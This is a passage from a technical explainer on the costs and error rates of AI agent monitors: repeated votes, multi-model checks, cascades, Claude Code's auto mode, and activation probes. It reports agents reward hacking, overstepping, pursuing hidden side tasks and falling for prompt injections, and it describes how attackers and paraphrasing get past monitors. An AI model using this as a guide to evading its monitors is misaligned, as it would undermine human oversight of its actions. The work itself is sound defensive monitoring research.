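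A developer can design the test around attacks that are hard to recognize, but it then needs more monitor runs. The monitor from the earlier resampling example flags harmless actions on 5% of runs and disguised attacks on 30%. A flag now multiplies the odds of danger by 6, but a "safe" vote multiplies them by only 0.74, because the monitor returns "safe" on most runs for both kinds of action. With the same error limits, the monitor would have to return "safe" 23 times in a row before the action could proceed. If the developer accepted missing 10% of these attacks, eight would be enough.

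Measuring a rule's error rates is better than deriving them from the formula. A developer can collect, say, 16 ratings for each of several hundred labelled actions and apply different rules to the stored ratings, as Liu and colleagues did for maths problems. Comparing each rule's decisions with the labels then gives its recall and false positive rate, including the effect of errors that all the ratings share.

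### What stopping saves in the reference session

Early stopping needs separate requests, because the developer has to see some answers before asking for more. In the reference session, each extra sample in its own request costs 0.80. With an average of 3.16 calls per action, stopping at three matching votes costs

$$1 + 2.16 \times 0.80 \approx 2.72$$

times as much as a single rating. That is well below the 4.19 for five separate requests, but above the 2.28 for five answers from one request.

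If the interface can return several answers per request, a developer can combine the two savings. The developer requests three answers at first, then two more in a second request only if the three differ, which happens on 14% of actions. The verdict is always the same as with five votes, and the session costs 1.80.

The delays differ even more. At three seconds per rating, and ignoring the time to read the prompt, 40 actions take:

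| How the developer collects the votes | Cost | Delay per session |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers in one request, then two more if they differ | 1.80 | 2.3 minutes |
| Five answers in one request | 2.28 | 2 minutes |
| One request at a time, stopping when three agree | 2.72 | 6.3 minutes |
| Three parallel requests, then two more if they differ | 2.83 | 2.3 minutes |
| Five separate requests in parallel, no stopping | 4.19 | 2 minutes |

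Sampling one vote at a time is hard to justify for a blocking monitor. It saves 0.11 compared with starting three requests together, but the agent waits four minutes longer. Published time savings can hide this delay. Aghazadeh and colleagues report that their method cut the average time per question from 46 seconds to 24, but they compared it with 16 samples run one after another. They note that a fixed number of samples can run in one batch.

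Early stopping also saves nothing when ratings are short and one request can return them all. With 30-token verdicts, the total is 0.84 for five answers in one request and 0.85 for requesting three and then sometimes two more, because the second request processes the prompt again.

A developer who buys finished verdicts from a service that charges per sample may also be charged for unnecessary samples. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can add samples without visibly breaking its stopping rule. The provider generates an extra answer after the rule is met and places it just before the last one. If the reordered votes wouldn't have triggered the rule any earlier, every sample in the customer's record looks necessary.

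### Two models, and a third if they disagree

Agreement is stronger evidence when the ratings come from methods that make different mistakes. Saparkhan and colleagues sampled answers from the same model using two methods, reasoning in words and writing a program, and stopped as soon as an answer from one method matched an answer from the other. This happened after the first two samples on 78.6% of problems. Accuracy was 85.4% with 4.3 samples on average, compared with 84.6% for 40 samples of reasoning in words. Stopping when the first two samples from the same method agreed was less accurate. When both methods gave the same wrong answer, the cause was usually the same misreading of the problem.

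Combining two models follows the same logic. *CLEV* (2025) describes the rule for models that grade answers:

1. Two different models each give a verdict.
2. If the verdicts match, that verdict is final.
3. If they differ, a stronger third model gives its own verdict, and the majority of the three wins.

If a monitor consults a third model only when the first two disagree, and there are only two possible verdicts, the result is always the same as if all three had voted, because the third could never outvote two that agree. When the first two differ, the third decides the verdict, so its accuracy on disputed actions matters more than its average accuracy. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each judge a case, and GPT-6 Astra settles it if they disagree on any label.

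In the reference session, two models of equal price cost 2.00 and three cost 3.00. Suppose the first two disagree on four random actions out of 40, and the third rates only those four. It has to process the history at each call, so it reads 22,500 tokens per call on average. The four calls add about 0.51 if none of that text is in its cache and about 0.25 if its cache lasts from one call to the next. Both figures are more than a tenth of a full monitor's cost, which would be 0.10. The total is 2.25 to 2.51, and more if the third model has a higher price. The first two models can run in parallel, so the agent waits for a second round only on the disputed actions.

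In *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, Medina (2026) tested how well agreement among mixed models indicates a right answer. Five workers running two different models answered 546 science questions over several rounds, and saw the group's leading answers between rounds. Their answers were right 81.1% of the time when they reached a consensus and 41.5% of the time when they did not. The method is too slow for a blocking monitor, since a larger version took about six times as long.

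If monitoring stops when the first two models agree, a third cannot correct a mistake they share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human labels. Adding a third model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges mostly repeated a classifier's confident errors. When they took the median of three judges' verdicts, it gave the same wrong answer in at least 82 of 84 cases at each of three reasoning settings.

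## Sending only doubtful actions to a second, costlier rating

A cascade rates every action once with a check that uses little compute, then sends only the doubtful actions to a second check that uses more. The second check can be a larger model or the same model allowed to reason for longer. The share of actions sent to it is the escalation rate. By contrast, calling a third model only when two others disagree still requires two full ratings of every action.

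### What a cascade costs and what it catches

If the first check costs $C_1$ per action, the second costs $C_2$, and the escalation rate is $e$, the average cost per action is

$$C = C_1 + e\,C_2$$

If the second check uses five times as much compute as the first and the monitor escalates 10% of actions, the average compute per action is 1.5 times that of the first check alone. Running only the second check on every action would take 5 times as much. Because dangerous actions are rare, almost all escalated actions are harmless, so the escalation rate is close to the first check's false positive rate.

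If an action is blocked only when both checks flag it, the rates multiply:

$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \qquad\qquad F = F_1 \times F_2$$

$R_1$ and $F_1$ are the first check's recall and false positive rate. $R_2$ and $F_2$ are the same rates for the second check, measured only on escalated actions, and they can differ from its rates on all actions. Suppose the first check flags 95% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 90% of the dangerous actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 85.5% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

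The cascade's recall can't exceed the first check's recall, $R_1$. If the first check clears a fifth of the dangerous actions, even a perfect second check leaves recall at 80%, because those actions never reach it. When a developer averages two models' scores, a high score from one can still flag an action that the other rated as safe. A cascade saves compute but can't recover actions the first check missed, so the first check should flag far more actions than the developer wants to block.

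### One threshold or two

With one threshold, the software allows every action that scores below it and escalates the rest to a second rating. With two, it allows actions that score below the lower threshold, escalates those in between, and blocks those above the higher threshold without a second rating.

Suppose 40% of dangerous actions score 9 or more on the first check, 50% score from 4 to 8, and 10% score below 4. For harmless actions the shares are 0.1%, 8% and 91.9%. The second check again confirms 90% of the dangerous actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

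| Design | Escalation rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 4 | 8.1% | 81% | 0.41% |
| Two thresholds, at 4 and 9 | 8.0% | 85% | 0.50% |

The upper threshold saves almost no compute, because so few actions score above it. Its main effect is to prevent the second check from mistakenly clearing the most obviously dangerous actions, but it also makes the monitor block about 950 more harmless actions per million.

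### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's monitor, which Anthropic launched in March 2026 under the name auto mode, is a cascade with one threshold. Each tool call goes through up to three steps:

1. **Exemptions.** The software applies the user's own allow and deny rules, then approves read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder. Developers can review those edits later through version control. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as a blanket permission for Python, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the monitor.
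2. **A one-token verdict.** The model answers yes or no to blocking, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. **Reasoning.** If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding.

Anthropic tested the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions:

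| Test set | Error measured | One-token verdict alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By the formulas above, reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared some actions that the one-token verdict had correctly flagged, about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the thefts.

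In the earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, the one-token verdict alone would raise about 93 true alarms and 85,000 false ones. Adding the second check would cut the false alarms to 4,000, but it would also cut the true ones to 83, so the monitor would miss ten more dangerous actions. That is a reasonable trade for a tool that people would switch off if it kept interrupting them, but a poor one for an agent with access to production systems. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

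### How much 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 overeager actions, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic thefts is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but those thefts provide little evidence about how often the monitor misses an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

The one-token verdict's 6.6% miss rate has an interval of about 2% to 17%. A second check can only clear actions, so adding one cannot reduce misses, but the size of the increase is estimated from five or six cases. Anthropic also tuned the one-token verdict on the same set of overeager actions, so its miss rate on new ones is probably higher.

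Anthropic has since strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. It did this in response to synthetic attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

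### The change of default and the comparison with people

The August 2026 change of default covered only some of Anthropic's plans. According to Anthropic's permission-mode documentation, auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or VS Code, and the monitor normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5.

A week before the August change, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the monitor's tokens. On Enterprise plans and developer accounts, the monitor's calls count towards token usage, unless Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the agent's own model requests. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had said only that the monitor might slightly affect token use, cost and delay. The overhead should be smaller than in the reference session, because the monitor doesn't read tool results or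 the agent's prose.

Anthropic justified the new default with an experiment on human approvers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

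The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer who might wipe a real database. But ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that they don't read the prompts closely either. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions manually as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of this difference could come from the kind of work they did.

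At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 15% of harmless sessions with 40 rated actions would contain at least one false block if the errors were independent. Vorwerck (*Running auto mode in production*, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, correct or not.

### When both checks read the same text

A second check that reads the same text as the first cannot find evidence missing from that text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a harmless-looking tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

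Wu and colleagues ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% in a simpler agent program without a monitor. These results don't measure the Claude-based monitor that Anthropic's customers use, but a different model would face the same problem if the command and the conversation contained no sign of danger.

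The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access, then gives the monitor a short report of what changed. If the monitor blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in monitor in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Giving the monitor a longer context worked much less well than giving it this report. Without the report, showing the monitor the full dialogue instead of only the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the monitor wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, a monitor that otherwise saw only the command left 1.0% of tasks harmed and blocked no safe twins.

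The report raised model costs only from $0.017 to $0.019 per task in tests on a separate benchmark, and the isolated run added about half a second to each allowed command. A developer can't avoid this delay by running only escalated commands in isolation, because the first check would clear a harmless-looking command before anyone saw what it did.

### How caching decides the saving

Auto mode's second check can reuse nearly all of the first one's cached prompt, because only the final instruction differs. In the reference session, one-token verdicts on all 40 actions cost 0.68. At the 8.5% escalation rate, 3.4 actions get a 300-token rating. Each rating reads its prompt from the cache and adds 0.02, so the session costs 0.75.

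If the changed instruction came first, none of the second ratings would use the cache, and the session would cost 1.12, more than giving every action a full rating.

The saving of a quarter is modest, but it grows as the reasoning gets longer. If careful reasoning takes 3,000 tokens, applying it to every action costs 3.88, while the cascade costs 0.99. The cascade also shortens the delay. At 100 tokens per second, writing 300-token ratings for 3.4 actions per session takes about ten seconds, instead of two minutes for all of them.

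A larger model from outside the cascade has no cached history. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) describes the same problem in coding agents that switch models between steps. In a simulation of 600 agent trajectories with near-perfect caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, so losing the cache was expensive.

Suppose a small model gives every action in the reference session a full rating, and 10% of actions go on to a model whose prices are five times as high. Each of those four calls works out as follows:

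- The history and rubric average 22,500 tokens, which cost 112,500 units at five times the input price.
- The 300-token rating costs 7,500 units.
- The total is 120,000 units, or 0.64.

Four calls to the large model add 2.56, so the session costs 3.56, not the 1.50 given by the simple formula. The formula's estimate is too low because it uses the large model's average cost per action from a session in which that model rates every action and reads mostly from its cache. A call without the cache costs about five times that average.

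| Design | Cost of the session |
|---|---|
| Small model, one-token verdict, then 300 tokens on 8.5% of actions | 0.75 |
| Small model, 300 tokens on every action | 1.00 |
| Small model on every action, large model on 10%, reading only the rubric and latest action | 1.48 |
| Small model on every action, large model on 10%, with its cache kept alive | 2.23 |
| Small model on every action, large model on 10%, reading everything afresh | 3.56 |
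| Large model on every action | 5.00 |

If the large model reads everything from scratch, the cascade stops saving money once it escalates about 16% of actions. Even if the small model were free, that limit would rise only to about 20%.

At December 2026 prices, using Claude Haiku 5.5 on every action and Claude Opus 5.5 on four costs about $0.40 per session with the uncached reading, although Haiku's input price is a fortieth of Opus's. Without that reading, the cost would seem to be $0.08.

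The table shows two ways to lower the cost. One is to keep the large model's cache alive between escalations. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each step of a conversation, notes that switching away from a model preserves its cache but doesn't extend it. Only the text added since the large model's last call is then billed at full price. With four escalations in 40 actions, though, the gap between calls could easily exceed a five-minute cache lifetime.

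The other way is to send the large model less text. If it reads only the rubric and the latest action, compute falls to 1.48, but it loses the detection that comes from reading the history. A short extract of the history, chosen by the small model, might keep some of that detection, but it would omit anything the small model overlooked.

Switching away from a model whose cache is warm can save money, because an expensive model with a cache can still cost more than a cheap one without. When *Switchcraft* replayed conversations with caching included, keeping the current model whenever it seemed good enough cost 7.3% more than choosing again at every step.

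For most monitors, it is better to start with a second check by the same model, using more reasoning. Using a larger model for the second check costs nearly five times as much, which is justified only if it removes enough additional false alarms or wrongly clears fewer real dangers.

### Escalating when the first model is unsure

Auto mode escalates actions that look dangerous. A developer can instead escalate actions the first model is unsure about, whichever verdict it gives. The simplest way is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its verdict, and escalate any action that scores below a threshold. This adds only a few tokens and works with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

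The stated confidence has two properties that matter, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that verdicts given with 80% confidence, for example, are correct about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that correct verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

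In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested sending unsure cases to a larger model. The test used 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students had shown they understood a maths problem, each labelled by three experts. One small model from each of three companies gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the cases it was unsure about went to a larger model from the same company. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

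| Small and large model | Escalation rate | Cost saved | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 76% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 49% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 81% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Only the Gemini cascade was measurably worse than its large model. Gemini Flash-Lite used three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100, so no threshold could separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 Nano was underconfident and sent almost half the cases to its large model. Haiku's confidence values were the most useful, because a correct verdict got a higher value than a wrong one 86% of the time. Even so, the Claude cascade could still have a loss of 0.039, more than the 0.026 measured for Gemini.

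The decisions that Haiku escalated were also hard for the large models. Opus's kappa on them was 0.47, far below its overall 0.82, and Haiku's was 0.21.

The simple cost formula reproduces Burleigh's savings because each decision concerned a separate, short conversation, so the large model had no long history to read. An agent monitor would save less. In the reference session, with a 7% escalation rate and a fivefold price difference, the formula predicts a saving of 73%, but the saving is 44% when uncached reading is included.

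Good calibration still doesn't show whether the larger model would do better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, studied two versions of the guard model Llama Guard, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. An ideal selector would send a case to the larger version only when the smaller was wrong and the larger was right. Just 5.09% of cases in the main test set met that condition.

Lee and colleagues tried to identify these cases using the small model's uncertainty. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Uncertainty scored 0.35 on average over six test sets, and three standard recalibration methods lowered this to between 0.17 and 0.29. A small network trained to recognize these cases reached 0.50. The small model's confidence applies only to its own answer and contains no information about the larger model's knowledge.

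### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can also set the confidence threshold from labelled cases rather than trusting the numbers a model states. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a method for models that judge which of two answers people would prefer:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human labels.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
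3. From that count, calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in a small sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate the developer accepts.
5. Do the same for each larger model in the cascade. Cases on which no model is confident enough get no verdict.

With a target of 85% agreement and an allowed 10% chance of failure, the cascade met its target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. Accepting every verdict that a model gave with at least 85% confidence met the target in fewer than 1% of trials, because the models were overconfident. To maintain its guarantee, the cascade judged only 63% of cases. A blocking monitor would have to refuse each remaining action or refer it to a person.

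Better confidence estimates can also cancel the cascade's saving. Jung and colleagues had each model imitate several human annotators and used the agreement among them as the model's confidence. With one imitated annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per case. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much, and the share of cases judged rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%. The models are now several generations old, but the method would multiply calls just as much today.

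The guarantee also needs a change to be useful for safety monitoring, because it limits only the average disagreement over all the cases a model judges. If 100 actions in a million are dangerous, a monitor that always answers "safe" agrees with a perfect expert 99.99% of the time. The developer has to limit the miss rate on dangerous actions separately, using dangerous test cases.

Developers usually have too few examples of dangerous actions to show that the first check rarely misses them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of dangerous actions, the check would have to catch every one in a test set of 59. For a limit of 1%, it would have to catch every one in a set of 299. Both figures assume that future dangerous actions will resemble the test cases, but an attacker has good reason to choose actions that don't.

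## Probes and small classifiers as the first check

The first check in a cascade runs on every action, so the cascade's total compute can't fall below what that check uses. In the reference session, the compute for one-token verdicts on all 40 actions comes to 0.68, and the longer ratings that follow add only 0.07. To get the total much lower, a developer needs a first check that doesn't process the trajectory again, such as an activation probe, which takes as input activations the monitored model has already computed.

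### From activations to an alarm

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which carry information about the text up to that point. A probe is a small classifier trained to find combinations of these numbers that tend to accompany dangerous text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like this:

1. The software copies the activations $h_t$ for token $t$ from one or more layers.
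2. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score $z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$.
3. It blends this score into a running average, $\bar{z}_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\bar{z}_{t-1}$, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.
4. It converts the average into a probability, $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-\bar{z}_t})$, and raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold.

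Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Copying the activations also takes little time. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that copying one layer from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%.

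Training takes more care, because the labels apply to whole conversations while the probe scores every token. Two conversations can open with the same harmless question, but only one may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's training error in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The highest-scoring tokens dominate the training, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless.

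### What a probe needs

A probe needs access to the model's activations. Companies that run their own models have this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. Customers who use a model through a commercial interface normally receive text but no activations, so only the provider can run a probe. Each probe is also trained for one particular model, so a developer who switches models has to train the probe again.

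Probes also need labelled training data, and the amounts vary widely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) used about 3,200 examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) used up to 153,000, and its probes were still improving at that size. A developer can add a new rule to a prompted monitor by writing it in the prompt, but needs labelled examples to train a probe on it.

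### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23% to the compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They screened inputs and outputs separately, which attackers learned to exploit. For example, an attacker could have the chatbot answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it half as often, but it used 50% more compute.

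They then put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433, \qquad \text{of which the first check accounts for} \quad \frac{0.333}{0.433} \approx 77\%$$

Even a free second check would therefore have saved less than a quarter of the bill.

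This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of the reduction came from updating the larger classifier to a newer, more efficient model. That change alone cut compute threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade.

In the final version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the smaller classifier. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the case. The table sets the compute of the older system at 100:

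| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then larger | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The newer classifier again accounts for a factor of 3, and putting the probe first accounts for a factor of about 14. If the older system still added 23% to the chatbot's compute, the new one would add less than 1%.

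The probe clearly lowers compute, but it doesn't clearly reduce false alarms. The flag rate of 0.05%, measured over a month of real traffic, is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic first published. But the version of the older system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%.

The gain in robustness is also less certain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. If serious weaknesses turned up at the same rate as in the older system, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one.

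### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. In their cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides only the cases where the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two figures probably come from different thresholds, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the prompts were equally long. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the lower error.

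The error measure also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting suits a chatbot with very few attackers, but the weighted average can be low even when the miss rate is high.

Long inputs caused the worst failures. A standard linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. This kind of probe missed nearly every long attack. Using the single highest score avoids the dilution, but a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high, and one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

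A compromise that averages the probe's scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average worked much better. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of long harmless prompts, although the probe was trained only on short examples. In this setup, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

Adaptive attacks remain a problem for both probes and language models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid attack requests inside stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

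Both companies' systems screen prompts or conversations, not agent actions. The danger in a conversation is usually in the text itself, but an agent can delete the wrong database in a trajectory where every sentence looks ordinary. These results don't show how well a probe would detect such an action.

### Small classifiers that read text

A developer without access to activations can train a small text classifier as the first check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that count words and letter sequences and run on ordinary processors. The classifiers screened prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, the small classifier settled 80% of prompts at nearly the best accuracy measured, and the cascade, which sent only the rest to a larger model, cost as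 little as a fifth as much as running the larger model on every prompt.

The word-count classifier labeled 72% of attacks from sources missing from its training data as safe with high confidence. Word counts carry little information about vocabulary the classifier was not trained on. Escalating only uncertain cases does not protect against such confident errors, so these attacks never reached the larger model.

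### Evidence from agent trajectories

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) comes closer to agent monitoring. Reward hacking means passing a task's automatic check without doing the task, for instance by faking the expected output. Belenky et al. trained a text model with only 14 million parameters to turn a trajectory into 128 numbers, then fitted a linear classifier to those numbers. The model reads the trajectory's text and does not use the agent's activations. Training took 15 hours on a laptop.

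On the same 442 test trajectories, the small classifier had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. With at most 5% false positives, the classifier caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the classifier costs 1,000 to 100,000 times less per trajectory.

However, the small classifier relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. On a larger test set, its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 without the reasoning, and a version trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. GPT-5.4 and two other judges averaged 0.917 on trajectories with the reasoning blanked out.

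The way the dataset was built may exaggerate the small classifier's success. A language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hacking trajectories to remove references to their instructions. The dataset's description mentions no such rewriting for the harmless trajectories, so the classifier may partly be detecting the rewriter's style. Paraphrasing can also defeat it. When another model paraphrased the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, the classifier missed 7 of them.

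Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, run the agent's trajectory through a separate open-weight model with 4 billion parameters and use a probe to score that model's activations. The method therefore works even without access to the agent's own internals. The separate model has to process the trajectory but generates no text. In tests, a verdict took 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 milliseconds for a guard model of the same size that generated a written answer.

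Their results also suggest why a probe can succeed where a written verdict fails. They built pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions, so only the tool's description determined whether the action was safe. The guard models' verdicts did no better than chance, but a probe inside the same models ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly.

Across six benchmarks, the plain probe had an average macro-F1 of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best guard model. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. Part of the probe's lead came from training on the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson held each benchmark out of training, the plain probe scored 62.6 and a refined version 65.7, against 61.1 for the guard model. A developer whose agents do something new should expect the smaller lead.

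### Probes on the agent's own activations

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested a probe that runs before each action. They gave four open-weight agents pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy. That fact determined whether a critical action was authorized. The probe read the agent's activations after the agent had reasoned but before it wrote the tool call.

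The probe's AUC was 0.94, about the same as that of a text monitor, a language model that read the agent's reasoning. The probe took about 100,000 operations per action, while the text monitor took about a hundred trillion, between 4 and 64 times as many as the agent's own turn. Each call to the text monitor also took 33 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the probe's check.

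Fayyazi and colleagues then used the probe to control the agents. At the first alarm in a session, the software made the agent redo the step with its activations shifted away from violations. At later alarms, the software asked an approver before running the action. Violations fell from 70% to 9% of test cases with Gemma-4, which still completed almost all authorized work, but only from 78% to 60% with gpt-oss.

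The probe mainly detects whether the agent itself treats the action as unauthorized. It therefore missed prompt injections at first, because the agents mistook the attacker's text for a request from the user. After the researchers refitted the probe on 29 tasks with injections, successful attacks on Gemma-4 in other tasks fell from 11.7% to 5.7%. A probe on the agent's activations can fail when the agent misunderstands the situation, which is a good reason to follow it with a check by a different model.

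Hollinsworth and colleagues tested much longer sessions, in which some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After every tool call, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe compared the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". This takes slightly more compute than a plain probe, because the model must process the question and the two answers.

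The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, and the strongest text monitors had 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as a monitor. The comparison doesn't show that a probe beats the best text monitor a developer could run, because the text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning and providers blocked many requests to commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5.

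### False alarms under attack

A probe can be very good at detecting an attack but poor at telling whether the agent gave in to it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test in which a probe flagged all 141 sessions where the agent took an unsafe action. The probe also flagged all 99 sessions where the agent saw the attack and stayed safe, and 18 of 40 with no attack. It had been trained to separate unsafe sessions from a mixture of all the others, so detecting the injected text was enough to do well.

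It is acceptable for a first check to flag failed attacks, because attacks are rare and the second check can clear those sessions. But if it flagged nearly half of ordinary sessions, the second check would run too often to save much compute. The training data should therefore include many attacks that the agent resisted, as well as routine work.

A probe with a high AUC can also detect poorly at a strict threshold, because AUC averages over every possible threshold. Gao tried to predict whether a small agent would carry out an injected instruction, with each case covering ten attempts at a task. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, one probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Another version of the probe had a false alarm rate of 19% on the test cases, at a threshold meant to keep it to at most 10%.

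Errors like these matter less in a cascade than in a system that stops the agent at the first alarm, because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check.

### What a probe saves in the reference session

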